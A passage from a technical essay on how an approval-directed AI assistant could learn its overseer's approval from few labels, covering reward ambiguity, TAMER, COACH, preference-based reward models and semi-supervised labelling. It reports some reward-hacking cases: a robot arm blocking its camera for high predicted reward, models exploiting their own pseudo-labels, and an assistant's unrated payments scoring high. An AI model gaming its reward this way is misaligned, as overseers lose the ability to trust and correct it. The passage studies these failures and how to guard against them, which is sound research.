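An overseer who labels 240 decisions a day could provide the first number of labels in a morning and the last in about 12 days. Doubling the number of rules increases the number of labels needed by only about 14, because $\ln 2 / 0.05 \approx 14$.

Christiano's hypotheses are incomplete, however. The learner can't use "the overseer approves of actions that lead to desired outcomes" to predict approval until it knows which outcomes she desires. If her behaviour leaves 1,000 possibilities for what she desires, and there are eight ways to link each one to approval, the learner has 8,000 rules to consider. It would still need only about 240 labels, so her behaviour doesn't have to reveal her desires precisely, as long as the correct possibility is among the 1,000.

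The calculation assumes that one rule is exactly right and that no label is mistaken. If the manager sometimes misclicks, the learner may discard the right rule. It could instead estimate how often each rule disagrees with her. For eight rules, about 1,150 labels are enough to put every estimate within five percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence. This figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its true value. If the best rule is wrong 20% of the time, more labels will reveal that error rate but won't lower it. The labelled cases must also resemble those the assistant will face, which becomes harder to ensure as its behaviour changes.

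### Different desires can explain the same behaviour

Step 2 of Christiano's argument is to infer what the overseer wants from what she does. Even if she chooses well apart from random mistakes, her behaviour doesn't fully determine her reward. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), it leaves open a "potential", a number attached to each situation that can change the reward without changing her choices. This makes no difference where actions have the same effects as before, but the inferred reward may favour the wrong actions where their effects differ. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that a learned reward can still transfer if the learner has seen behaviour in environments that work in sufficiently different ways.

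Armstrong and Mindermann describe a harder problem, which more environments may not solve. They represent a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For any reward, some planner produces the same policy, since a planner can ignore the reward and output $\pi$. This is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

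The obvious remedy is Occam's razor, which here means choosing the pair that the shortest computer program can describe. But several absurd pairs are also short:

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Follows $\pi$ whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for following $\pi$, 0 otherwise | She wants only to do exactly what she does |
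| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for following $\pi$, 0 otherwise | She dislikes everything she does and always does it |
| Negative of the true planner | Negative of the true reward | She wants the opposite of what she really wants and consistently fails to get it |

Every pair has to contain enough information to produce $\pi$. The first three add only a few lines of code to $\pi$, so they are close to the shortest possible. The fourth is about as short as the true pair.

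Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that Occam's razor would favour the absurd pairs also requires the true pair to be longer. They conjecture that it is, because it must specify each bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate wants from biases.

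A critic can reply that the true pair, though complicated, isn't necessarily longer than the others. Suppose the shortest way to generate human behaviour is to apply the true planner to the true reward. The first three pairs would then have to include both to produce $\pi$, which would make them slightly longer than the true pair. The critic can also point to physics. Empty laws plus a complete list of events would fit every observation, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature.

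In Armstrong and Mindermann's defence, the true pair also specifies which choices are biases, and the policy alone doesn't. Unless a short program can infer this from the policy, the true pair must be longer. Nobody has proved whether such a program exists, so the conjecture remains open. The fourth pair is a problem either way, because at best simplicity favours the true reward over its negative by a few symbols.

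The learner therefore needs assumptions that it can't get from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and think people share them, because people often agree about what someone else wants. What people say they want can help, but only if the learner assumes that they are sincere and know themselves fairly well.

A person's bias can even help a learner infer her preferences, if the learner assumes the right bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her choice doesn't show which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a learner that knows she is an optimist can tell which one she prefers.

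The problem is less serious for an approval predictor, which only has to predict ratings, not find the one true reward. Labels can also rule out some of the absurd explanations. If the manager wanted nothing, she would rate everything the same, and if she wanted the opposite of what she seems to want, her ratings would be reversed. A few ratings would be strong evidence against both explanations.

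The second pair is harder to rule out. If a manager's only goal were to act exactly as she already does, she would approve of the assistant whenever it acted as she would, and many real ratings would fit that pattern. To rule it out, the learner needs labels on actions that she would never take herself but might still welcome, such as checking 4,000 old contracts for the same error. Labels on the assistant's own proposals are more likely to cover such actions than records of her behaviour are.

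Part of the problem remains because approval means the rating she would give after long thought. She will give most of her labels with less thought, so the learner still has to infer which features of a quick rating reflect what she wants and which are mistakes she would correct. It can test its inferences on a small number of slow, careful ratings.

### When the same result earns different ratings

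According to step 3, the overseer approves of actions that lead to what she wants, but she may also care about how the assistant acted and whether it had permission. Suppose the manager had read half of the contracts in the class "signed within a week" before they went out. She rates those 0.9 and the rest 0.2. A predictor given only the outcome class predicts the average, about 0.55, for every contract. With 25 labels, the standard error of that average is only 0.07, so the estimate looks precise even though it is wrong for both groups.

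For yes-or-no verdicts, the highest possible accuracy of a predictor that sees only the outcome class is

$$\sum_o P(o)\,\max(q_o,\,1-q_o)$$

where $P(o)$ is the share of actions in class $o$ and $q_o$ is the share of those that she approves. Suppose the 20 classes are equally common. In 15 of them 95% of the verdicts agree, and in the other five they split 60 to 40. The predictor can be right at most $0.75 \times 0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.60 \approx 86\%$ of the time, however many labels it has.

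The learner could divide the classes further, by whether she had read the document and whether she had given permission. That turns 20 classes into 80 and leaves about six of the 500 labels per class, so the standard error can be as high as 0.20. Each additional yes-or-no distinction doubles the number of classes again.

A broader definition of "outcome" would avoid the division, since the manager's annoyance at learning that the contract was sent without her is also a consequence of sending it. But the mail server doesn't record annoyance, and collecting such reactions would be close to collecting approval labels.

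Christiano's argument doesn't require a predictor that sees only outcomes, so the learner can add a correction:

$$\hat V(s,a) \;=\; \sum_{o} \hat P(o \mid s,a)\,\hat g(o) \;+\; \hat h(s,a)$$

The extra term $\hat h$ covers the part of approval that outcomes don't explain, and the learner has to fit it to approval labels. If the manager's objections follow simple rules, such as "nothing leaves the office unread", this may not take many labels. Under the earlier assumptions, ten more yes-or-no questions about her rules would add about 139 labels. But if she decides each exception on its own merits, $\hat h$ could need nearly as many labels as predicting approval directly.

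### When does predicting outcomes teach approval?

*Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (Lee, Lei and colleagues, 2020) proves conditions under which training on one task, called a pretext task, reduces the number of labels needed for another. The pretext task needs no labels. For example, a model can learn to predict the colours in a picture from the rest of the picture. If the real task is to tell deserts, forests and seas apart, a model that predicts colours well has probably learned much of what it needs.

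The same approach could work for approval. Let $X_1$ be a situation and an action, $X_2$ a list of numbers describing what followed, and $Y$ the overseer's verdict. The learner first trains a model to predict $X_2$ from $X_1$. It then uses the approval labels to fit a linear function from the model's predictions to $Y$.

In the simplest case, $X_1$ tells the learner nothing more about $X_2$ once it knows $Y$. The best prediction of the outcome is then

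$$\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid X_1] \;=\; \sum_{y} P(Y=y \mid X_1)\;\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid Y=y]$$

The predicted outcome is a weighted average of the mean outcomes for each verdict, where the weights are the verdicts' probabilities. If those means differ enough, a linear function can recover the probabilities from the prediction. The number of labels needed then grows with the number of possible verdicts rather than with the complexity of the situations and actions.

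Lee and colleagues say that this condition is rarely met in practice, and it fails for the office assistant. The manager may approve of both filing an invoice and emailing a contract, but only the email can lead to a signature. The learner therefore can't tell which outcome to expect from her approval alone.

Their more general result allows for a hidden variable, such as the type of task. With $k$ possible verdicts, $m$ types of task and $n$ labels, the extra error is at most about

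$$\sigma^2\frac{km}{n} \;+\; \frac{\epsilon_{CI}^2}{\beta^2} \;+\; \frac{\epsilon_{pre}^2}{\beta^2}$$

The first term comes from label noise, $\sigma^2$, and shrinks as the overseer provides more labels. In the second, $\epsilon_{CI}$ measures how much the action still reveals about the outcome once the verdict and the type of task are known. In the third, $\epsilon_{pre}$ measures how far the outcome model is from the best possible one. More approval labels don't reduce either of these. The number $\beta$ is larger when outcomes depend more strongly on the verdict and the type of task.

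With two verdicts and 20 types of task, $km$ is 40, so the number of labels needed would be some multiple of 40. The average outcomes for all 40 combinations must also be linearly independent, which means that none of them can be a weighted sum of the others. The log must therefore record at least 40 numbers about each outcome. A log that shows only whether the client opened, answered and signed an email records three.

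Recording more numbers wouldn't be enough if they didn't reflect what the manager cares about. If clients responded the same way whether or not she had read the contract, the average outcomes for approved and unapproved contract emails would be identical, and the guarantee would no longer apply. If the averages differed slightly, the guarantee could apply but would be weak, because making $\beta$ ten times smaller multiplies the last two terms by 100. A log that also recorded whether she later recalled or corrected the email might separate the two groups, if she did so often enough when she disapproved.

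## Supervised learning of an approval predictor

A learner must eventually fit a function to the overseer's judgements, however much it learns from outcome data. Early experiments did this with key presses from people watching Tetris, and later ones used hundreds of thousands of comparisons between language models' answers. A few hundred judgements can be enough for a narrow task. Pretraining reduces the number needed for broader tasks, but it helps less where people's tastes differ.

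### From judgements to scores

The office assistant's designers could fit an approval predictor as follows:

1. The manager judges a sample of actions. Each record holds the situation $s$, the action $a$ and a verdict $y$, which is 1 if she approves and 0 if she doesn't.
2. A model gives each action a score $r(s,a)$, and the logistic function $\sigma(r) = 1/(1+e^{-r})$ turns the score into a probability of approval. A score of 0 means 50%, and a score of 2 means 88%.
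3. Training adjusts the model to reduce the logistic loss, averaged over all the records:

$$-\big[\,y\ln\sigma(r) + (1-y)\ln(1-\sigma(r))\,\big]$$

4. The designers check the predictions against verdicts that they kept out of training.

If the score is 2, the loss is 0.13 when the manager approves and 2.13 when she disapproves, so confident mistakes change the model most.

When the manager compares two actions instead, designers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two scores:

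$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid s) = \sigma\big(r(s,a_1) - r(s,a_2)\big)$$

A gap of 1 between two actions' scores means a 73% chance that she prefers the higher-scoring action, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Chess ratings work similarly. Training minimises $-\ln\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$.

The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score in a situation doesn't change the predictions. The scores therefore have no natural zero, but a few yes-or-no verdicts can set one, so that the assistant can reject every option when all of them score below zero. The choice of loss also matters when labels contain mistakes. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, earlier work found that binary classification did better than the Bradley-Terry model on noisy labels.

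Designers can use the finished predictor in two ways. They can have the assistant generate several candidate actions and take the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-$N$ sampling. Or they can train the assistant by reinforcement learning until it tends to propose high-scoring actions. The second method requires less computation after training, but it moves the assistant towards behaviour that the manager hasn't labelled. Both methods also favour actions that the predictor overrates.

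### TAMER and the Tetris trainers

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), an agent that is close to approval-directed. A person watches it act and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. TAMER fits a model $\hat H(s,a)$ to these ratings by supervised learning and then takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

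TAMER doesn't add up future ratings, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects. It also learns nothing when the trainer gives no rating, since the trainer may have looked away or left.

Knox and Stone had nine people train agents to play Tetris and told them to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of real training. By their third game, the agents were clearing 66 lines per game on average. One reinforcement learning method, which learned from the game's own reward, cleared five lines by the third game and took 120 games to reach 50.

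Other methods that learned from outcomes eventually cleared far more lines. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies its best players, reached 586,103 lines per game, but it needed 3,000 games and had learned nothing useful in the first 500. Most of the human trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Their knowledge of Tetris or TAMER's simple linear model may have limited the agent's performance.

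The trainers' skill affected the results of a second task, in which 19 people taught a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so TAMER spread each rating over what the car had done between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. Over 20 attempts, the average TAMER agent collected more reward than the two agents that learned from the reward itself. But the agents taught by the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the better of those two.

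Tetris players can often tell a bad move at a glance, so these experiments don't show how well the method would work for judgements that take longer.

### When the overseer's standards move

Knox and Stone suspected, but hadn't tested, that trainers expect more as an agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by asking people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. For two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route.

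Participants rated the first step of that route on a scale from −50 to 50, and whether they praised or blamed it depended on what the dog had done before. The average rating was +9.8 among people whose dog had behaved badly, −18.3 among those whose dog had behaved acceptably, and −10.8 among those whose dog had behaved well.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call an advantage:

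$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the agent's current policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the value of following that policy from $s$ onward. Once the agent always takes a good action, that action is no better than its usual behaviour, so the advantage falls to zero and the trainer stops praising the action even though it is still right.

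A predictor can go wrong if it treats every rating as a measurement of the same fixed quantity. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a robot to stay still in front of a ball, giving it many rewards in quick succession. They then trained it to move towards a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, and they gave it one more reward. The robot then moved, because the single reward was weaker than the earlier bursts and lowered the predicted rating for staying still below the rating for moving.

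Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), avoids this by using feedback to change the agent's behaviour directly. Any positive rating, however small, makes the action more likely. The robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, though the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm worked. COACH doesn't build an approval predictor, so designers who want one need another way to handle changing standards.

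Comparisons offer one, as Christiano suggested. To see why, suppose the manager's rating at time $t$ is $q(s,a) - b_t$, where $q$ is the quality of the action and $b_t$ is her current standard. If she rates two drafts in the same sitting, the difference between her ratings is

$$\big[q(s,a_1) - b_t\big] - \big[q(s,a_2) - b_t\big] = q(s,a_1) - q(s,a_2)$$

For example, a rater might give one email 0.7 in January and a better one 0.6 in March because her standards have risen. A predictor fitted to both ratings would learn that the January email was better. If she compared the two emails directly, she would rank them correctly in either month, because she would apply the same standard to both.

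The cancellation fails if her standard rises more for some actions than for others. For example, once the assistant stops making factual errors, she may start to care about tone and prefer a draft she would have rejected before. Her old comparisons would then mislead the predictor as much as her old ratings.

People also seem to compare behaviours more reliably than they score them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that consistent comparisons were much easier to get than consistent scores, especially for simulated robots. Machine judges provide weaker, indirect evidence. In *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a model's comparisons of robot behaviour correlated with human ratings at 0.55, while its scores of single cases correlated at 0.42. All the models in that test did better with comparisons.

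### Training on a few hundred comparisons

Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train agents on tasks far more complex than TAMER's. They ran three processes at once. The agent used reinforcement learning to increase the reward predicted by a reward model. People watched pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each lasting one or two seconds, and chose the better clip. The reward model learned from these choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, scoring each clip by the sum of its predicted rewards.

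The researchers also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of either choice therefore never falls below 5%, which limits the loss on any one answer to at most 3. Otherwise, one misclick on an obvious pair with a score gap of 8 would produce a loss of about 8.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly matched agents trained on the true reward |
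| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most, and as good as the true reward or better on some |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Almost exactly level for much of the time |

Contractors supplied most of the labels for the robot tasks and Atari games, and the researchers supplied the labels for the last three behaviours. Comparisons took three to five seconds on average.

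Christiano and colleagues put the share of the agent's interactions that people judged at about 0.1% in the conference abstract. In the paper itself, Christiano and colleagues put it at less than 1%, and their conclusion mentions a saving of "roughly 3 orders of magnitude". The Atari figure can be worked out from the appendix to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Each agent practised for 50 million steps, and each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so people saw at most

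$$\frac{5{,}500 \times 2 \times 25}{50{,}000{,}000} = 0.55\%$$

of the steps. "Less than 1%" therefore describes the Atari experiments better than "about 0.1%". The experiments were also cheap. An Atari run cost about $25 in computing, and 5,000 labels would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

The timing of the labels mattered as well as their number. The Atari runs began with 500 comparisons, and the rest were collected at a falling rate during training so that later labels covered new behaviour. In a test that used only labels from the start of training, some agents playing the tennis-like game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the agents then reached situations where the missing part mattered.

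The agent sometimes learned more from people's judgements than from the game's own score. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that explores at random seldom gets past another car, so it earns little reward. Human judges tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the resulting agent beat one trained on the true score with a similar algorithm. But in Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

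These agents weren't approval-directed in Christiano's sense. They maximised the sum of predicted rewards over time, so they could accept a step people would dislike to reach later ones people would like. TAMER's one-step rule is closer to his proposal. Either kind of agent could use the same reward model, but clips show judges both an action and its immediate result, so the labels mix approval of the two.

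### What pretraining leaves for the labels to do

The reward models of 2017 had to learn from comparisons both how to interpret the screen and what people wanted to see there. A reward model for text usually starts from a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of writing. Its designers replace the last layer with a linear one, which turns the model's internal features $\phi(s,a)$ into a score:

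$$r(s,a) = w^\top \phi(s,a)$$

The features may already reflect whether a client is likely to take offence, whether a deleted file can be recovered, and how managers tend to react to surprises. Approval labels are then needed mainly to set the weights $w$, which select the considerations that matter to this overseer, and to calibrate the scores, so that a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the overseer prefers the higher-scoring option.

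Under a standard approximation, fitting $d$ weights to $n$ labels adds about $d/2n$ to the average loss on new cases, provided that $n$ is much larger than $d$ and some choice of weights describes the overseer correctly. With 50 useful features and 500 labels, the extra loss is 0.05, compared with a total loss of 0.69 for guessing. A learner fitting 5,000 weights would need 50,000 labels for the same extra loss. Designers usually adjust the rest of the network too, so the number of labels needed in practice depends on more than the number of features.

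General-purpose models can already judge many answers without this extra training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models, mostly on picking the one good answer out of four, where guessing would score 25%. The best, an eight-billion-parameter model from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* set, scored 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model given only written instructions for judging, scored 79.5%. Both models date from 2025, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

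The test measures approval only indirectly. A model scores well mostly by recognising answers that are correct, safe and on topic, which a pretrained model can learn from public text. But public text doesn't show whether a particular manager wants to read contracts before they go out.

### How accuracy grows with the number of labels

Designers can also pretrain a reward model on judgements that people made for other reasons. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred, which gave them about 15 million comparisons. They then trained models on three smaller datasets, with and without this pretraining.

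The table shows how often the models correctly predicted users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots. Guessing would score 50%. The scores are adjusted for people's preferences about length and formatting.

| Labels in the second stage | Who gave them | 7B model, no votes | 7B model, with votes | 72B model, no votes | 72B model, with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
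| About 7,000 (HelpSteer2) | Trained human annotators | 63.3% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| About 100,000 (UltraFeedback) | GPT-4 | 63.2% | 63.9% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| About 800,000 (RLHFlow) | A mixture of people and models | 66.2% | 66.8% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, although Wang and colleagues describe all three datasets as human preferences. Its 100,000 machine labels gave about the same accuracy as 7,000 labels from trained people. Accuracy was only about three points higher with 800,000 labels than with 7,000. The datasets also differ in subject and quality, so the table does not isolate the effect of adding labels.

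Pretraining on votes helped most when labels were scarce. On a test of well-written but wrong answers, it raised the smaller model's accuracy from 78.9% to 86.6% with 7,000 labels, but only from 83.4% to 85.7% with 800,000. The 7,000-label result is more useful for an overseer who can label a few thousand actions.

The effect of more votes also depended on the type of judgement. As Wang and colleagues added votes, the models steadily got better at spotting planted errors and irrelevant answers. The largest model also improved on questions with a known right answer, but the smallest didn't. On tests of personal preference, more votes didn't help models of any size.

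Researchers can measure the effect of the number of labels more cleanly when a program supplies them all. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a large reward model as a stand-in for the human judge and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. A curve based on the square root of a logarithm fitted the results well, which would mean that more labels keep helping, but by less and less. The experiment measured how much the chosen answers improved according to the large model's scores, not how accurately the small models predicted human choices.

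How labels are collected may matter more than how many there are. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind updated the reward model and the language model together as labels arrived, and chose comparisons partly by how uncertain the reward model was. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched a system trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance. Extrapolating from their results, they expect a million labels to match a billion.

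None of these experiments varied only the number of labels from one overseer, though designers of an approval-directed agent would most want that measurement. The low accuracy on Chatbot Arena choices also doesn't show how well a predictor would predict one person's choices, because the data came from many people with different tastes.

### Where labelled examples run out

The simplest difficulty is that some actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is a permanent deletion, there is a 61% chance that 500 randomly chosen labels will include no deletions. The predictor could be wrong about every deletion and still be right 99.9% of the time. Even checking deletions directly takes a long time. If the manager approves of 100 deletions in a row, the true rate of disapproval could still be about 3%. Being 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 approvals in a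 row, which would take her more than 12 days at 240 judgements a day.

Wang and colleagues found that a model can be slow to learn less common patterns. StackExchange voters more often prefer the longer of two answers. Early in training, the model predicted their preference correctly 82% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the shorter-answer cases then rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each equal gain required multiplying the data by the same factor.

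New kinds of action are harder still, because a predictor can be confident about cases unlike anything in its training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant's emails save the manager up to ten minutes each, and that the predictor has learned to add 0.2 to the score for every minute saved. An email that saves ten minutes scores 2, which gives a predicted 88% chance of approval. The company then lets the assistant make payments, which the manager has never rated. Paying a supplier without asking saves an hour, so it scores 12, and the predicted chance of approval is over 99.99%.

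*RewardBench 2* (Malik et al.) tested models mainly on prompts that hadn't appeared in other tests, and leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format, since the new test offered four answers per prompt instead of two. A model that judges 95% of pairs correctly, with independent errors, would rank the good answer above all three bad ones only 86% of the time. The new test also used harder tasks, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliar prompts alone.

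Malik and colleagues also found that a reward model with a high test score isn't necessarily good for training. Results could get much worse if the reward model and the agent came from different families of language model. This may be because the agent then produces answers unlike those the reward model scores accurately.

Disagreement between raters causes a different kind of error. Suppose half the staff strongly prefer short emails and the other half strongly prefer long ones. Across all their comparisons, each length wins half the time, so the Bradley-Terry model gives both the same score, as it would if nobody cared about length. More labels from the same people would only reduce the uncertainty around those equal scores.

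Wang and colleagues suspect that such disagreement explains why more votes didn't improve predictions of personal preference. Length and formatting heavily influenced the choices of Chatbot Arena users and GPT-4, but had much less influence on HelpSteer2's trained annotators, who followed written guidelines. Adjusting for style made the largest model look better, but extra votes still didn't improve predictions.

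For an approval-directed agent, other people's labels can be worse than the overseer's own mistakes. If the manager clicks the wrong option at random 10% of the time, an action that she prefers with probability $p$ wins $0.1 + 0.8p$ of her comparisons. The margins shrink, but whichever action she prefers still comes out ahead. Now suppose she prefers short emails 60% of the time, and a quarter of the labels come from a deputy who prefers long ones 95% of the time. Short emails win only

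$$0.75 \times 0.60 + 0.25 \times 0.05 \approx 46\%$$

of the comparisons, so the assistant writes long ones. A predictor that knows who gave each label can learn the two sets of preferences separately, but it then has fewer labels for each person.

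## Semi-supervised learning from unlabelled actions and cheaper signals

The simplest semi-supervised methods add only unlabelled actions to the overseer's labels, and the approval predictor fills in the missing labels. Others add side information that is easier to collect than the true label but informative about it, such as what happened after an action or an AI model's estimate of the rating. Filling in labels can greatly reduce the number the overseer must provide, but it can also reinforce the predictor's mistakes. A method that Christiano proposed in 2016 reduces this risk by checking the predicted labels against a random sample of true ones.

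### Pseudo-labelling

A pseudo-label is a predictor's guess that its designers treat as a real label in further training. Suppose the manager has rated 200 of the office assistant's 50,000 actions. Pseudo-labelling, or self-training, would use the other 49,800 like this:

1. The designers train an approval predictor on the 200 rated actions.
2. The predictor estimates the chance that she would approve of each unrated action.
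3. Where the predictor is confident enough, say above 95% either way, the designers round its estimate to "approve" or "disapprove". They leave out the rest.
4. They train the predictor again on the real labels and the pseudo-labels together.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, because the new predictor may be confident about more actions.

With $n$ rated and $m$ unrated actions, step 4 minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(s_i,a_i,y_i)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[c_j>\tau]\;\ell(s_j,a_j,\hat y_j)$$

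where $\ell$ is the logistic loss, $\hat y_j$ is a pseudo-label, $c_j$ is the predictor's confidence in it, $\tau$ is the threshold and $\lambda$ sets how much the pseudo-labels count.

The pseudo-labels contain no new judgements by the manager, so any benefit must come from how the unrated actions are grouped. Training on these rounded guesses pushes predictions towards 0 or 1, which tends to move the boundary between approval and disapproval out of dense groups of similar actions. This helps with supplier invoices that look alike, but not with a signed contract and its nearly identical draft, which the manager may judge differently.

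An early error can become permanent. Suppose the manager would object to any contract that goes out before she has read it, but her 200 labels don't include one. Unread contracts resemble routine emails, so the predictor gives them a 97% chance of approval, and 2,000 of them enter the training set as approved. She then rates five others and rejects them all. If every example counts equally, 2,000 of the 2,005 are approvals and the predictor becomes 99.8% confident, so raising the threshold to 99% wouldn't remove the mistake.

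*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) measures a similar effect in language models that generate their own rewards, using questions with known answers, which makes the errors easy to count. The model answers a question many times and rewards the answers that match the most common one. If the most common answer is right, every reward is correct. If it is wrong, the answers that match it are wrongly rewarded and the right answers wrongly go unrewarded. For example, when 70% of the answers agree on a mistake and 20% are right, 90% of the rewards are wrong.

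Setting each answer's reward equal to its frequency reduces the error when the majority is wrong. If the remaining 10% share a third answer, the average error falls from 0.90 to 0.66. But when the majority is right, this softer reward raises the average error from 0 to 0.26.

Early results from such training can be misleading. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cites work in which models trained on their own majority votes improved at first, then collapsed as they learned to exploit their own pseudo-labels.

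### Robot rewards from a few annotated episodes

*Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) tested how few annotations a simulated robot arm needs. The four tasks were putting an object in a box, inserting an object, sliding an object and stacking a banana. For each task, the researchers had about 8,000 logged episodes and used half of them to train a reward model. The agent then learned from the logs alone.

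In one experiment, Konyushkova and colleagues trained a reward model using 16 to 47 episodes per task that were annotated with exactly when the robot arm had succeeded. They labelled every moment of the remaining episodes as a failure, even though some of those episodes were successful. Despite this crude assumption, agents trained with the reward model performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. A reward model trained only on the annotated episodes did much worse on most tasks, and seldom matched the first model even with eight times as many annotations.

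In another experiment, the reward model had 181 to 371 successful episodes per task to learn from, but no labels for when success occurred. The researchers first assumed that it came after a fixed time. To refine these labels, they split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to relabel the other half, so neither learned directly from its own predictions. Repeating this made the results less sensitive to the chosen settings. Agents that only imitated the successful episodes reached between a third and two-thirds of the score achieved with the true reward.

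Konyushkova and colleagues used another 59 to 101 annotated episodes per task to choose between reward models, so the total number of annotations was higher than the headline figures. The insertion task used 16 annotated episodes for training and 101 for choosing a model. The total of 117 is still only about 3% of the episodes available for reward learning. A program produced the annotations from the true reward, so the experiment left out human error.

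A training algorithm that used the learned reward to decide which logged actions to imitate did well on all four tasks. A second algorithm failed completely with a learned reward, although it could reach reasonable scores on two of the tasks with the true reward. Konyushkova and colleagues suggest that imitation makes an agent less sensitive to mistakes in the reward.

Marking unlabelled data as failure would work badly for the office assistant. In the robot logs, an episode ended 20 steps after success and otherwise ran for 400, so most moments were failures. But most of the assistant's actions are probably acceptable, so a predictor trained to treat every unrated action as bad would get most of them wrong.

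### Treating unlabelled actions as a mixture

Xu and Denil (2020), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, avoid this assumption by treating the agent's unlabelled behaviour as a mixture of good and bad. Let $\eta$ be the share that is good. Let $R^0$ be the average loss when training treats a set of examples as bad. For the unlabelled set $u$, the good examples $p$ and the bad examples $n$,

$$R^0_u = \eta R^0_p + (1-\eta)R^0_n \quad\Longrightarrow\quad (1-\eta)R^0_n = R^0_u - \eta R^0_p$$

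Designers can use approved and unlabelled actions to estimate how well a predictor recognises bad ones, even if nobody has marked any actions as bad. This works only if the approved examples are typical of all good actions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the assistant's actions are good, $R^0_p$ is 2.30 and $R^0_u$ is 2.10. The bad actions then contribute $2.10 - 0.9 \times 2.30 = 0.03$, an average loss of 0.30 each. If the designers wrongly set $\eta$ to 0.85, the estimated average rises to 0.97. If they set it to 0.95, the estimate becomes negative, which is impossible for this loss. Xu and Denil use a version that limits how far below zero the estimate can go, but they still have to set $\eta$ by hand.

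In Xu and Denil's experiments, a value of 0.5 worked best on a task in which a robot arm lifts a toy banana. With lower values the model classified everything as a failure, and with higher values it classified everything as a success. The right value should rise as the agent improves, but they kept it fixed during training.

Xu and Denil also used the method to detect when a reward model is unreliable. They treated states with reward annotations as reliable and the agent's own states as a mix of reliable and unreliable, then set the predicted reward to zero wherever a classifier labelled it unreliable. The annotations came from 50 episodes for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. With an ordinary reward model, the arm earned high predicted rewards by moving its gripper out of the camera's view or blocking the camera. The classifier suppressed those rewards, and the lifting agent did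 about as well as one trained on the true reward.

The same safeguard could stop an approval predictor from giving a very high score to the first payment the assistant makes without asking. It would also withhold high scores from unfamiliar actions that the manager would welcome, until she had rated some of them.

### Pseudo-labels for comparisons

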